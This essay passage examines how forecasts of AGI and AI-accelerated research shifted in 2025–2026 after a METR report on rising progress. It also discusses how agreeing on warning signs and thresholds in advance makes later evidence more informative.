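A missed forecast should change later ones, but how much depends on why the forecaster thinks it missed. The panel's ratings changed only slightly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

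Experts on the panel also gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and superforecasters 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, requiring a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone could badly underestimate progress on a coding benchmark and still have good reasons for such a late date. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risks.

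Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers have moved much further. Sarma and colleagues note that the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. They add that rewording the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. A change of that size is convincing only if the wording stayed the same and forecasts made by other methods moved in the same direction, as Sarma and colleagues say most did.

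The sharpest revision of 2026 came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. After METR estimated in November that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled, Eli Lifland moved his median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the group's reasoning that METR had attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI itself and that, if that is right, the AI-driven acceleration is about five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland's colleagues also expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

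Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, had given this kind of acceleration a probability of only about 4%, a surprisal of 4.6 bits, because the group had expected benchmark trends to slow down if anything. The surprise alone would not justify bringing the date forward by three years. The stated cause is a stronger reason, because research that AI has already sped up could produce better AI, which would speed up research again. The update is therefore only as reliable as METR's estimate of AI's share.

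Zvi agrees with the direction of these updates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks many people were only correcting for having disbelieved Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims about their progress. That seems a little harsh, because a company has commercial reasons to talk up its models, and an outside check is stronger evidence than its own claims. The check also surprised some specialists. Zvi recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

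Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and has called for a pause. This is consistent with his position in his debate with Yudkowsky, since he had always expected progress to be fast as well as gradual.

On Metaculus, by contrast, the crowd's median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, although models were improving rapidly. A crowd's median comes with no agreed reason, but the question's wording may partly explain the shift. A single system must pass several tests chosen years ago, including a conversation test in which it has to seem human and the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. If no developer enters a system for those tests, the date moves later even as capability rises. The July forecast also came before METR's November report, so it could not reflect the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecast.

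### Warning signs named in advance

People who can't agree what a surprise means after it happens could try to agree beforehand. In 2017 Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no such agreed signal would exist. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where volunteers were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm may add little to what people already know from the smoke, but it lets everybody know that everybody else knows, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

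He thought AI would produce warning signs but no clear alarm, because experts would keep disagreeing about each new result until very late. He also described asking a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions. He concluded that people who are sure AGI is decades away often can't say what they expect to see on the way there.

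In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), named after the birds that warned miners of poisonous gas, Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed asking experts which milestones a major advance would depend on, and which milestones would make others possible. The answers form a diagram with arrows from each milestone to those it would make possible. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because progress there would open the way to many others.

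The method depends on experts getting the arrows right. Someone reasoning from how people learn would probably have put ordinary office work well before an Olympiad gold medal. AI systems won gold first, and more than a year later the models in Hong's trial still fell short on office tasks. A canary also doesn't solve the social problem that concerned Yudkowsky, because people can agree on a sign and still disagree about whether to act on it. The reaction to METR's report fits his account rather well. Much of its message was already public, but many people changed their minds only when a respected outside group confirmed it.

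Even so, naming a sign in advance makes it better evidence. Suppose observers follow 20 skills, and each has a 5% chance of an unusually large gain in a given year without a transition and a 40% chance with one. If they choose one skill beforehand and it makes such a gain, the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.05 = 8, which raises a 5% prior probability of a transition to about 30%. If they instead count a gain in any of the skills, and the skills vary independently, they will see at least one 64% of the time without a transition and almost always with one. The ratio is then about 1.6, which raises the probability only to about 8%.

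A recorded forecast can also show that a surprising event proves little. In February 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded their probabilities that an AI would win IMO gold by 2025. Christiano gave it under 8% and Yudkowsky over 16%. Neither expected it, but Yudkowsky's probability was at least twice Christiano's, so a reader who had found their views equally credible should have moved to at least 67% for Yudkowsky's when it happened. That is a real shift, though much smaller than the headlines would suggest. This holds only if each man's number followed from his theory and the result met the terms they had agreed.

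Organisations have begun to specify in advance which signs should change a forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering the assumption that AGI is far off if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they largely automate more than half of AI research. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot that asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what acceleration and social effects they would expect if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical evaluation results. This records the interpretation in advance as well as the sign, so a forecaster who later dismisses such a result has to contradict a written answer.

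A threshold is useful only if measurements are precise enough to show whether it has been crossed. Anthropic had set its doubling threshold in advance, but METR's estimate was too uncertain to settle whether the company had crossed it. To use an unforeseen proof as a sign of a sudden rise in capability, forecasters would have to specify the list of problems, the computing budget, the permitted hints and the number of successes that would count as a break from the trend before anyone runs the new model.
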